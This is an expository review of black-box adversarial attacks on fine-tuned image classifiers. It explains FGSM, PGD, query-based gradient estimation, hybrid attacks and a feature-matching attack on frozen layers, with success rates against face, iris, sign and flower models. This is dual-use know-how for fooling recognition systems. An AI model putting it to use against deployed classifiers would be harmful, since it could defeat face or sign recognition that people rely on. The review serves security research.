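# Black-box adversarial attacks on fine-tuned models, and what they assume about shared layers and architecture

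## How fine-tuned models are built and what a black-box attacker may know

Transfer learning means adapting a machine-learning model trained for one task to another task. In image recognition, this usually involves downloading a neural network that a company or university trained on a million or more photographs, replacing its last layer, and continuing the training on a much smaller collection, such as pictures of a firm's employees or of traffic signs.

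These classifiers, like neural networks generally, are vulnerable to adversarial examples. These are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. An attacker who has the classifier's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can compute such an input directly. Companies seldom publish a product's weights, but anyone can download the public network that the product was built from, and much of that network may remain unchanged in the product. How much this helps an attacker depends on how the owner adapted the network and how much the attacker knows about those changes.

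### Copying and freezing layers

The downloaded network is the source model, and the adapted network, which the attacker wants to fool, is the target model. Some papers call them the "teacher" and the "student". *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) describes how the owner adapts a source model with $N$ layers. The owner copies the first $N-1$ layers with their weights and replaces the last layer, which sorted images into the old classes, with a new layer that has one output for each new class. The owner then trains the network on the new data while keeping the weights of the first $K$ layers fixed, or "frozen", so training changes only the other $N-K$ layers.

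The choice of $K$ gives three modes:

- With $K = N-1$, training changes only the new last layer. The copied part then acts as a fixed feature extractor, or backbone: a function that turns an image into a vector of numbers. The new layer, the head, is a simple classifier on top of that vector.
- With $K$ somewhere between 0 and $N-1$, the early layers stay frozen and the later ones adapt to the new task.
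- With $K = 0$, every layer adapts. This is full fine-tuning, and the source model's weights are only the point from which training starts.

People fine-tune existing models because training from scratch takes data and computing time that most of them lack. Google's InceptionV3, a 48-layer network and a common source model at the time, took two weeks to train on eight graphics processors, using about 1.28 million labelled images. In a small test, Wang and colleagues started from VGG-Face, a public face recognition network, and trained a target model to tell 65 people apart from only 10 pictures of each. It reached 93.47% accuracy. The same architecture with random starting weights did little better than guessing, which would be right about 1.5% of the time.

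The paper also tests all three modes on four tasks, with more training data. For the middle mode, it reports the best value of $K$ found.

| Task | Source model | Last layer only | Later layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (65 people) | VGG-Face | 98.55% | 98.00% (14 of 16 frozen) | 75.85% |
| Irises (1,000 people) | VGG16 | 88.27% | 88.22% (14 of 16 frozen) | 81.72% |
| Traffic signs (43 types) | VGG16 | 62.51% | 96.16% (10 of 16 frozen) | 94.39% |
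| Flowers (102 types) | ResNet50 | 43.63% | 92.45% (10 of 50 frozen) | 95.59% |

The usual advice is to freeze most layers when the new task resembles the old one and to retrain more of them when it does not. The face, sign and flower recognition tasks fit this advice, but iris recognition does not fit it well. Its source model was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things, yet freezing nearly all the layers worked best. The more likely reason is a lack of data, since the training set had only 16 pictures per person.

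Scarce training data matters for security because it pushes owners towards the mode that leaves the most of the public network unchanged. When Wang and colleagues cut the face data from 90 pictures per person to 50, a target model with 13 frozen layers fell to 19.1% accuracy, while one with only its last layer retrained still reached 97.69%. Last-layer training also takes the least computation of the three modes. For both reasons, many deep learning frameworks had made it their default by 2018.

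The public backbones have changed since then. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) uses networks that learned their features from unlabelled images. Some are vision transformers, a newer design than the networks in the table. The economic argument is the same. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its taxonomy of attacks that organisations become more exposed as they rely more on pre-trained models.

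### Adversarial examples

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that makes a network output a chosen wrong label, and they found a change that is hard to see for every network and image they tried. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the images hardly readable, but adversarial changes with a standard deviation about sixteen times smaller brought accuracy to zero.

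Later work mostly fixes the size of the change in advance and searches for the most damaging one that fits. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies*, write the problem for a classifier $f$ and a clean image $x$ as

$$\underset{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\ \ell(f(\hat{x}), \hat{y}).$$

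Here $\hat{x}$ is the altered image, $\hat{y}$ is a wrong label, and $\ell$ is a loss that gets smaller as the classifier's output gets closer to $\hat{y}$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker can change every pixel value at once, each by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.05 lets each one change by about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

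A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the label $\hat{y}$ that the attacker chose beforehand, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. Targeted attacks are strictly harder, so a success rate means little unless the type of attack is specified.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of why so small a budget is enough. Take a linear classifier that multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The budget stays the same as images get bigger, but the effect grows with $n$, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Random noise has no such effect because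 its contributions tend to cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them, which gave them the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss used to train the network, $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the true label. The attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$ to find, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it makes the correct answer less likely. The attack then takes a single step of the full budget in that direction. On ImageNet photographs, a budget of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the output of GoogLeNet, a leading network at the time.

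Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes and the projection $\Pi$ pulls any pixel that has left its budget back to the limit. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but at almost the same loss. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, and it became a standard tool.

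Both formulas move the image away from the true label. A targeted attack instead moves it towards a label the attacker chooses. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) repeatedly raises the log-probability of the class that the network rated least likely for the clean image, so a dog might be classified as an airplane. This rules out the easy successes that an untargeted attack can have on a dataset with many similar classes, where the label may only change to a similar one.

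### White, grey and black boxes

Every one of these methods needs the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which can't be computed without the network's weights. Much of the research on black-box attacks is about finding a replacement for this gradient.

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data, weights and architecture (the design of its layers and connections). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but may be able to send it inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, so the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data.

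Fine-tuned models are hard to classify under this scheme, because an attacker can know everything about the source model and almost nothing about the target. Arakelyan and colleagues address this by listing what an attacker might know about the target: its dataset, its final weights, its backbone, and the mode and depth of the tuning. The setting is white-box if the attacker knows all of these and black-box if the attacker knows none. Their grey-box experiments cover the intermediate cases in which the attacker knows at least the backbone's weights. By that standard, the attack of Wang and colleagues is grey-box, because it assumes knowledge of the source model and of the frozen layers. However, Wang and colleagues call the target a black box, and Zhang and colleagues count the same attack among "black-box attacks on fine-tuned models", or BAFT.

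The disagreement is only about words, but it makes the labels poor evidence of how hard an attack's setting was. If "black-box" describes any attack made without seeing the target model's own weights, a black-box attack can still assume a great deal.

### Borrowing a gradient or estimating one

One replacement for the missing gradient is the gradient of another model. The attacker runs FGSM or PGD on a surrogate model whose weights are at hand, then sends the finished image to the target model. Such surrogate-based attacks depend on transferability, the degree to which an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. (In spite of the name, this is a separate idea from transfer learning.)

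Szegedy and colleagues had already found that adversarial examples transfer between networks, but unevenly. Examples made on a small digit-reading network fooled a wider one 6.6% of the time, while examples made on the wider network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Stronger random noise fooled neither. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found higher rates on the same kind of data, with at least 49% of examples transferring between neural networks trained on separate fifths of a training set. Their perturbation budget of 0.3 was large, but digit images tolerate it because nearly every pixel is either ink or background. They also trained a simple surrogate on a target's answers to 800 queries and used it to make classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs.

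Papernot and colleagues define transferability for two models $f$ and $f'$ by counting the inputs $x$ for which

$$f'(x) \neq f'(x + \delta_x),$$

where $\delta_x$ is a perturbation made to fool $f$. Their definition takes the inputs from a task that both models solve. A source model and a model fine-tuned from it usually break that condition, since their classes differ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a target model with the classes "batteries" and "alarm clock". ImageNet has no batteries, and it has three sorts of clock, none of them an alarm clock. The attacker holds a source model with a perfectly good gradient but has no label $y$ to put into the loss. Attacks on fine-tuned models need some way around this.

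Query-based attacks need no surrogate. The attacker sends the target model many slightly different versions of an image and works out from the answers which way to go. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimate the gradient of an output score $F$ by adding random noise vectors $\delta_i$ to the image and averaging them, each weighted by the score it produced:

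$$\nabla F(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\, F(x+\sigma\delta_i).$$

Here $n$ is the number of queries and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The noise vectors come in opposite pairs, which reduces the variance of the estimate. PGD then uses this estimate in place of the true gradient.

Score-based attacks use the probabilities or confidence values that a model returns with its labels, while decision-based attacks use only the top label. Ilyas and colleagues tested targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier with each kind of access, at a perturbation budget of 0.05. With all the scores, their attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, it succeeded on 93.6% and took a median of 49,624 queries. With the top label alone, it succeeded on 90% and took a median of 2.7 million. At the price they quote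 for one commercial service, $2.40 per thousand queries, the label-only attack would cost roughly $6,500 per image.

Those numbers depend as much on the methods of 2018 as on the value of the information. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, had shown that an attacker who sees only labels can find very small perturbations, about as small as those from attacks with full access to gradients. Their attack starts from an image that the model puts in a wrong class. It then moves towards the original image in random steps along the border of that class, keeping only the steps that stay on the wrong side. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, adapted a strong score-based attack to the case where only the top score is visible, and found that a label-only attack mostly beat it. NIST reports that recent attacks typically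 need fewer than 1,000 queries.

An attacker can also combine the two approaches. Suya and colleagues call an attack "hybrid" if it takes a starting point or a search direction from a surrogate and then corrects it with queries. This is a natural choice for an attacker who has the source model but not the target, because even a poor surrogate gradient can reduce the number of queries needed.

### Six things an attacker may or may not know

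For a fine-tuned target, an attacker's position comes down to six items. The cases that follow differ in which of these they assume.

- The source model's weights. An attacker who has them can compute exactly what any frozen layer outputs for any image.
- The source model's architecture. It comes with the weights, but an attacker can also know it alone, for instance that the target is some ResNet50.
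- The number of frozen layers, $K$. This marks where the public part of the target model ends and the private part begins.
- The target labels. Even these can be secret: when Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, it published no list of its classes.
- Examples of target data. Suya and colleagues separate how closely such data match the target's own training data from whether there are enough of them to train a useful surrogate. They add that a pre-trained model can stand in for data, because whoever downloads it benefits indirectly from the images behind it.
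- The target model's outputs. The attacker may see all the scores, a few of them, only the top label, or nothing at all before the final attempt.

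## Why fine-tuned models were studied less than models trained from scratch

Adapting a public network was already routine by 2018, but researchers who attack such models have repeatedly reported little earlier work on them. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) wrote that few studies had considered the robustness of transfer learning, and that they knew of none on how it changes a model's robustness to black-box attacks. They said earlier work assumed a model trained from scratch on data from a single domain. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues still called attacks on fine-tuned models "less studied" and named only two earlier black-box attacks, one by Wang, Yao and colleagues from 2018 and their own from 2020. In January 2025, Arakelyan and colleagues described the robustness of models tuned on known backbones as "largely unexplored".

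Authors have an interest in presenting their subject as neglected, so these statements need checking. The 2018 attack is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the 2020 claim. Arakelyan and colleagues cite none of the three earlier attacks. Part of the apparent neglect therefore comes from inconsistent vocabulary, since papers on much the same subject use "transfer learning", "fine-tuned models", "pre-trained encoders" or "backbones" and often don't cite one another. But there are better reasons to think the subject received less attention, starting with how researchers usually test transfer attacks.

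### Benchmarks with one dataset and one set of labels

In the usual test, a researcher downloads several networks trained on the same benchmark, such as ImageNet, makes adversarial examples on one of them and counts how many fool the others. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, object that this test varies the architecture but not the training data or labels. They think it has probably made transfer attacks look more effective than they are, since a real attacker may not have the target's data. The test usually excludes fine-tuned models because their labels differ from the benchmark's.

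Recent work still focuses on transfer between models trained for the same task. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) makes solving "identical tasks" a condition of transfer between two models. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) survey more than a hundred transfer attacks and sort them into six classes by method. They rerun the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, mostly with a ResNet-50 surrogate, against ordinary ImageNet networks and five defences. The survey gives one paragraph each to transfer between datasets and transfer between domains, although it calls transfer between domains the most challenging setting. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses the same kind of images, surrogate architecture and perturbation budget (16/255),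 and calls this the commonly used protocol.

General surveys of black-box attacks have a similar gap. Suya and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's queries, feedback and data, but not by whether the target was fine-tuned from a public network.

Results on fine-tuned models are scarce because models trained from scratch were more convenient to study. Researchers could have tested models with different labels, and a few did. Inkawhich and colleagues cite earlier work by Naseer and others, who trained a network to produce untargeted perturbations that transfer between models with no labels in common.

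### When the source model lacks the label

The mismatch between label sets is a more technical obstacle. Let $f_A(x)_k$ be the probability that the source model gives to class $k$. For an image with label $y$, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

$$\ell(f_A(x), y) = -\log f_A(x)_y,$$

and both FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of this number. For a target model's "batteries" class, which ImageNet lacks, the source model has no $f_A(x)_y$ to put into the formula, and so no gradient. An attacker who wants the target to answer "batteries" for some other picture is stuck for the same reason, having no probability to raise.

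"Alarm clock" has the opposite problem: too many near matches. Zhang and colleagues ran artistic pictures of alarm clocks through an ImageNet network and averaged the output probabilities. The averages were 0.54 for "analog clock", 0.14 for "stopwatch" and 0.08 for "wall clock". For clip art, "analog clock" got only 0.36, and nearly half of the probability went to classes outside the top three. "Digital clock", which a person matching the labels by hand might well have chosen, was not in the top three for either kind of picture.

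Suppose the attacker settles on "analog clock" anyway and runs an untargeted attack. The source model's loss may rise only because the altered picture looks more like a wall clock, while the target model still classifies it as "alarm clock". So part of the attacker's gradient reflects distinctions that the target model doesn't make.

This is not very serious for untargeted attacks. The attacker can push the image away from whatever class the source model assigns to the clean version, with the same risk as for the alarm clock. The attacker can also do without labels, as Arakelyan and colleagues do by pushing an image's feature vector away from its starting point.

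Targeted attacks are harder because the attacker needs a class in the surrogate to aim for. Inkawhich and colleagues solve this with a proxy class. They first send the target model some images from each of the surrogate's classes and tabulate its top predictions for each class. If the target model tends to classify ladybugs as "spider", an attacker who wants that output can push an image towards the surrogate's "ladybug" class.

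To test the idea, they grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones and divided these into two sets of 15, one for the attacker's models and one for the target models. In the harder of two divisions, the attacker's set had all four groups of dogs and the target set had both groups of cats. The attacks still reliably reached a variety of target classes. Attacking the surrogate's intermediate features seemed to work better than attacking its output, which makes sense if the two models share features but have different boundaries between classes.

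The proxy method requires a few queries and sample images for the surrogate's classes. The other solutions also need extra data. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used another labelled dataset with the right classes to attack a model for STL10, which has 10 classes, while the source model had 1,000. In 2022, they used the source model's average predictions as a stand-in label, which requires some pictures of each target class. The label mismatch therefore made attacks on fine-tuned models less convenient but not impossible.

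### Why hybrid attacks do not carry over

The same mismatch disables the hybrid attacks, which correct a surrogate's gradient with queries and had just become the most efficient black-box methods.

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, start from gradient estimation with random directions, much as Ilyas and colleagues do. An ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels has about 270,000 values, so a random direction is almost always a poor guess. Their method, prior-guided random gradient-free search, tilts each direction $u_i$ towards the surrogate's gradient:

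$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\;\overline{(I - vv^\top)\,\xi_i}.$$

Here $v$ is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and $\xi_i$ is a random direction. The matrix $I - vv^\top$ removes the part of $\xi_i$ that lies along $v$, and the bar means the result is scaled to length 1. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the search relies on the surrogate.

The best $\lambda$ depends on the cosine similarity $\alpha$ between $v$ and the target's true gradient, which the attacker can estimate with some extra queries. For $q$ random directions and $D$ pixel values, Cheng and colleagues prove that the attacker should use $v$ alone once

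$$\alpha^2 \ge \frac{2q-1}{D+2q-2}.$$

With $D = 270{,}000$ and $q = 50$, this happens at an $\alpha$ of about 0.02, so a surrogate gradient can be almost at right angles to the true one and still be a better guide than 50 random directions. That should help an attack on a fine-tuned model, because the source model's gradient is probably distorted but still related to the target's. But $v$ is the gradient of the surrogate's loss for the label $y$, so it can't be computed without that label.

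The subspace attack, introduced in *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019), has the same requirement. The attacker holds several reference models. At each step, the attack picks one at random, computes its loss gradient for the image's label, and uses two queries to test whether moving along that gradient helps against the target. Against an ImageNet network, the attack needed 462 queries on average and failed on 1.1% of images, compared with 887 queries and 4.2% for the best earlier method tested.

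Yan and colleagues also tested how much the reference models' training data matters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, reference models trained on the target's own training images brought the mean down to 59 queries. When they were trained on only 2,000 other images, the mean rose to 519 and the failure rate rose from 1.4% to 9.6%, though randomly switching off parts of the reference models brought failures below 1%. The method therefore works with different training data, and it also worked on a target with a very different architecture. But the reference models always had the same ten classes as the target. The tests of prior-guided search that *Back in Black* (2021) reviews also stay within ImageNet, with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

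For this reason, Zhang and colleagues left both methods out of their main comparison in 2022. They used TREMBA instead, which searches a compressed space and needs no surrogate gradient during the search. One of their side experiments, however, amounts to prior-guided search with stand-in labels. Its queries were not limited to a compressed space, and it fooled the target model on 51.85% of the test images, using 989 queries on average. The highest possible rate was 72.02%, the share of images the model classified correctly before the attack. A targeted version succeeded on only 8.79%. Their full method uses the same stand-in labels in a compressed space and does far better, so the adapted search was probably limited mainly by the number of pixel values it had to search rather than by the labels.

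### The cost of covering every kind of tuning

Studying fine-tuned models takes more work than studying transfer between ImageNet networks, all of which researchers can download. They have to train the fine-tuned targets themselves, and there are many possible combinations of backbone, new task, number of frozen layers and head design.

To give an idea of the scale, Arakelyan and colleagues trained 352 models from 21 backbones on four datasets, with one or three new layers, and compared about 20,000 combinations of surrogate, target and attack. Even so, they either trained only the new layers or retrained the whole model. They did not cover the common middle case, in which the owner freezes some early layers and retrains the rest.

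The computation required is a good explanation for the lack of systematic comparisons, but it doesn't explain well why there were no studies at all, since retraining a last layer takes little computation and a useful experiment can be small. For example, the four target tasks that Zhang and colleagues used in 2022 had between 1,941 and 3,551 training images each.

### Whether the claim still holds

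A small literature on attacks against public encoders (another word for backbones) already existed when Arakelyan and colleagues called the field largely unexplored. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) described the security of pre-trained encoders as not yet thoroughly investigated, and introduced AdvEncoder, which makes one perturbation or patch meant to fool every model built on a given encoder. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) cited three such attacks, one of them aimed at models after fine-tuning, and proposed a defence. Arakelyan and colleagues' description fits better if it refers to systematic comparison of what an attacker knows.

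The literature has grown since. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, test encoders from ten training methods and compare their attack with five earlier ones. They believe it is the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders, though the 2018 attack by Wang, Yao and colleagues also imitated the features of a chosen image. Work on defence has grown too, and includes *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026).

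Besides classifiers, researchers have also attacked foundation models, which are large networks that serve many tasks with little or no retraining. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) tests one attack on image classification, captioning, retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation. *VEAttack* (2025) attacks the image encoders inside models that answer questions about pictures.

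Most of this work gives the attacker the same encoder that the target uses, and there is much less evidence about attacks without that assumption. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attacks transferred poorly to different models and to fully fine-tuned ones. Tuning with low-rank adapters, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, gave no protection. *VEAttack* reports that perturbations made on the heavily adapted encoders of two vision-language models hardly worked on other models. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) tests transfer between different public encoders, but on ImageNet classification and without fine-tuning.

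Researchers have mostly studied full fine-tuning and unknown architectures separately. The 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues is one of the few that allow for both. Arakelyan and colleagues ran 20,000 comparisons, but always paired a surrogate and a target from the same backbone.

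## An attack that knows which layers were frozen

The attack that Wang and colleagues published in 2018 uses no labels, so missing labels are not a problem. The attacker picks an image from the class that the target model should wrongly report, such as a photograph of another person, and alters the original image until the source model computes nearly the same features for both. If the target model contains the same layers, it will probably give both images the same label.

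The attacker needs the source model's weights, the number of frozen layers $K$, and one image of the class to imitate. The attacker can't see the retrained layers' weights or the owner's training data, and sends almost no queries (the paper gives one as an example), so they can't correct the altered image by trial and error.

Wang and colleagues defend these assumptions by pointing to common practice. Most popular source models are public, and an attacker could obtain a private one by posing as a customer who wants to build on it. The researchers think an attacker can also learn $K$ easily, because services such as Google Cloud ML describe their procedure in public tutorials. This argument is weaker, since a tutorial gives only the default and an owner may have chosen something else. The paper therefore also tests attackers who have the wrong $K$.

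### Matching the features of another image

The basic method comes from *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016). They altered images so that a network's internal features resembled those of a second image, the guide. They tested 100 random pairs on Caffenet, an ImageNet network, and changed each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases, although the method did not use that label. When images made with one network were tested on others, those networks misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the guide's class. Matching features in one network is therefore a poor way to make a targeted attack on an unrelated one. A fine-tuned model is a better target because it may contain an exact copy of the layers that the attacker used.

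Let $g_K$ be the function that the first $K$ layers compute and $h$ the rest of the target model, so that $f(x) = h(g_K(x))$. The attacker knows $g_K$ but not $h$. For an original image $x$ and a guide image $x_t$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\ \|g_K(\hat{x}) - g_K(x_t)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(\hat{x}, x) < P,$$

where $d$ measures the visible change and $P$ is the budget for it. If the match were perfect, then

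$$f(\hat{x}) = h(g_K(\hat{x})) = h(g_K(x_t)) = f(x_t).$$

This holds for any $h$. The retrained layers receive the same numbers for both pictures, so they must give the same output, regardless of how long the owner trained them or what the new classes are. But the altered image gets whatever label the target model gives the guide, so the attacker needs a guide that the model classifies correctly.

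The argument assumes that each layer takes its input only from the layer before it. This isn't true of ResNet50 and InceptionV3, which have shortcuts that skip several layers. Wang and colleagues point out that the argument still works for blocks of layers, since each block takes its input only from the previous block.

Their budget differs from the $\varepsilon$ of most other attacks. They measure the change with DSSIM, a score based on how people perceive differences between images. It starts from a similarity score that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images $x$ and $y$:

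$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the pixel values, $\sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance, and the $C$s are small constants. DSSIM is $(1-\mathrm{SSIM})/2$, so identical images score 0. The experiments use a version that repeats the comparison at several resolutions. When Wang and colleagues limited the Euclidean distance instead, at a similar success rate, the attack often left patterns on the faces that looked like tattoos. They set the DSSIM budgets by inspecting the images, and these budgets have no fixed conversion to an $\varepsilon$.

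To solve the problem, the attacker replaces the hard limit with a penalty, $\lambda \max(d(\hat{x},x) - P,\, 0)^2$, and runs 2,000 steps of a standard optimiser on their own machine. This takes about two minutes per pair of images on one graphics processor.

An untargeted attack also needs a guide image, because the method has no other way to find a direction out of the original class. The attacker takes five guide images from different classes, runs the attack with each, and keeps the altered image whose features come closest to its guide's. The resulting wrong label may not be one of those five classes.

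### How close the match has to be

The budget rules out a perfect match in practice, so the attack's success depends on how much error the retrained layers tolerate. This is easy to work out when the owner retrained only the last layer, because $h$ is then a linear classifier. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, prove that a linear classifier's label stays the same as long as the disturbance is too small to erase the winning class's lead over any other class. They use this to show when a model is safe from an attack, but the same inequality also gives a condition under which a feature-matching attack is sure to work.

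Let the head's score for class $k$ be $w_k \cdot z + b_k$, where $z$ is the feature vector. Let $\gamma_k$ be the lead of the guide's class $t$ over class $k$ on the guide image, and let $e = g_K(\hat{x}) - g_K(x_t)$ be the error in the match. On the altered image, the lead becomes

$$\gamma_k + (w_t - w_k)\cdot e \;\ge\; \gamma_k - \|w_t - w_k\|_2\,\|e\|_2,$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The altered image therefore gets the label $t$ whenever

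$$\|e\|_2 < \frac{\gamma_k}{\|w_t - w_k\|_2} \quad \text{for every } k \neq t.$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is only one rival class, the guide's class leads it by 6, and the difference between their weight vectors has norm 2. An error of size 2.5 can reduce the lead by at most 5, leaving at least 1, and any error smaller than 3 keeps the target label. A larger error may also keep it, depending on its direction. An error of size 4 could reduce the lead by 8, but only if it points in exactly the worst direction, and an error at right angles to $w_t - w_k$ would not change the lead.

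Suppose also that the original image and the guide start 10 apart in feature space. The attacker then has to remove a little over 70% of that distance to be certain of success. Sabour and colleagues removed more than that at a late layer of Caffenet, where an average of 12% of the distance remained. At the second convolutional layer, however, 66% remained.

Early layers are also worse for the attacker because more private layers follow them. Steunou and colleagues bound the effect of a non-linear head by its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. An attacker who can't see the retrained layers doesn't know this constant, so they can't tell beforehand whether a match is good enough.

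### Success on four tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on the face, iris, traffic sign and flower models. For each task they used the tuning mode that had given the best accuracy, so the number of frozen layers varies. From test images that the model classified correctly, they drew 1,000 random pairs of original and guide images for the targeted attacks. Random pairing makes the attack harder than it would be if the attacker could choose a similar-looking guide. The face pairs often combined a man with a woman, or people with different skin tones.

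| Task | Frozen layers | Budget (DSSIM) | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (65 people) | 15 of 16 | 0.003 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises (1,000 people) | 15 of 16 | 0.005 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (43 types) | 10 of 16 | 0.01 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers (102 types) | 0 of 50 | 0.003 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

(The paper also gives the traffic sign budget as 0.005 in another passage, with the same success rates.)

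The attack's targeted success rate is high when the owner froze every layer except the last, and less than half as high when the owner froze 10 layers. When the owner retrained the whole network, the rate is no better than chance, which is about 1% for 102 flower classes.

However, the four tasks also differ in their images, number of classes, budget and, in part, source model, so the table alone doesn't prove that the frozen layers make the difference. The paper's tests of commercial toolkits offer a better comparison. There, the attack reached 99.4% targeted success on the same 102 flowers, at the same budget, against a model with only its last layer retrained. That model came from VGG16 instead of ResNet50, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it rules out the flower images as the reason for the failure. The attack also reached 87.4% targeted success against a model built with PyTorch's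 tutorial, even though training had changed every layer, probably because that training was short and gentle. This suggests that the attack depends on how far the weights have moved, and that freezing matters because it keeps them in place.

The untargeted result for irises is weak evidence for the method because the iris model makes mistakes under almost any disturbance. When Wang and colleagues removed a random 2% of the pixels, its accuracy fell from 88.27% to 51.93%. They did not find this sensitivity in the other three tasks. Untargeted success on irises also stayed close to 100% whichever layer the attacker matched, so the altered images probably worked mostly as noise.

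The 2018 results come from convolutional networks that are small by current standards, but the method has carried over to newer designs. In 2026, Lei and colleagues also matched the features of a guide image and had high targeted success against a frozen copy of CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images and text. The 2018 percentages are best read as a comparison between kinds of tuning, not as estimates for models in use today.

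### What a wrong guess of K costs

These figures are all for an attacker who knows $K$. To see how much this knowledge helps, Wang and colleagues repeated the attack at every layer of the source model, against the same target models.

On the face model, the attack worked best at layer 15, the last frozen one. Targeted success stayed above 88.4% from layer 13 on, but was about 1.2% at layer 10 and below, no better than a random guess among 65 people. The choice of layer mattered less on the iris model, where targeted success was at least 95.9% from layer 13 on and less than 40% at layer 10 and below.

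The attack fails at early layers because the attacker can't get close to a perfect match there. Layer 10 of the face model is an exact copy of the source model's layer 10, so a perfect match at that layer would be just as good as one at layer 15. But early layers respond to simple parts of a picture, such as lines and edges, and imitating another picture's edges takes more visible change than the budget allows. The distances that Sabour and colleagues measured on Caffenet support this explanation. The larger number of outputs at early layers is at best part of the reason they are harder to match. Caffenet's third convolutional layer outputs about 65,000 numbers and an earlier normalisation layer only about 43,000, yet the attack came closer to the guide at the third convolutional layer.

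On the traffic sign model, targeted success peaked when the attack matched features at layer 10, the last frozen layer. Matching is harder at earlier layers, as it is on faces. The owner has retrained the later layers, so features that match in the source model no longer match in the target. The flower model had no peak because training had changed every layer.

Freezing fewer layers therefore gives some protection even against an attacker who knows $K$ exactly, because the attacker must then match an earlier layer. The amount of protection probably depends on the budget. At layer 10, the attack had 43.7% targeted success on traffic signs and about 1.2% on faces, and the traffic sign budget was apparently more than three times as large. The two source models also had different training data, so the budget may not fully explain the difference.

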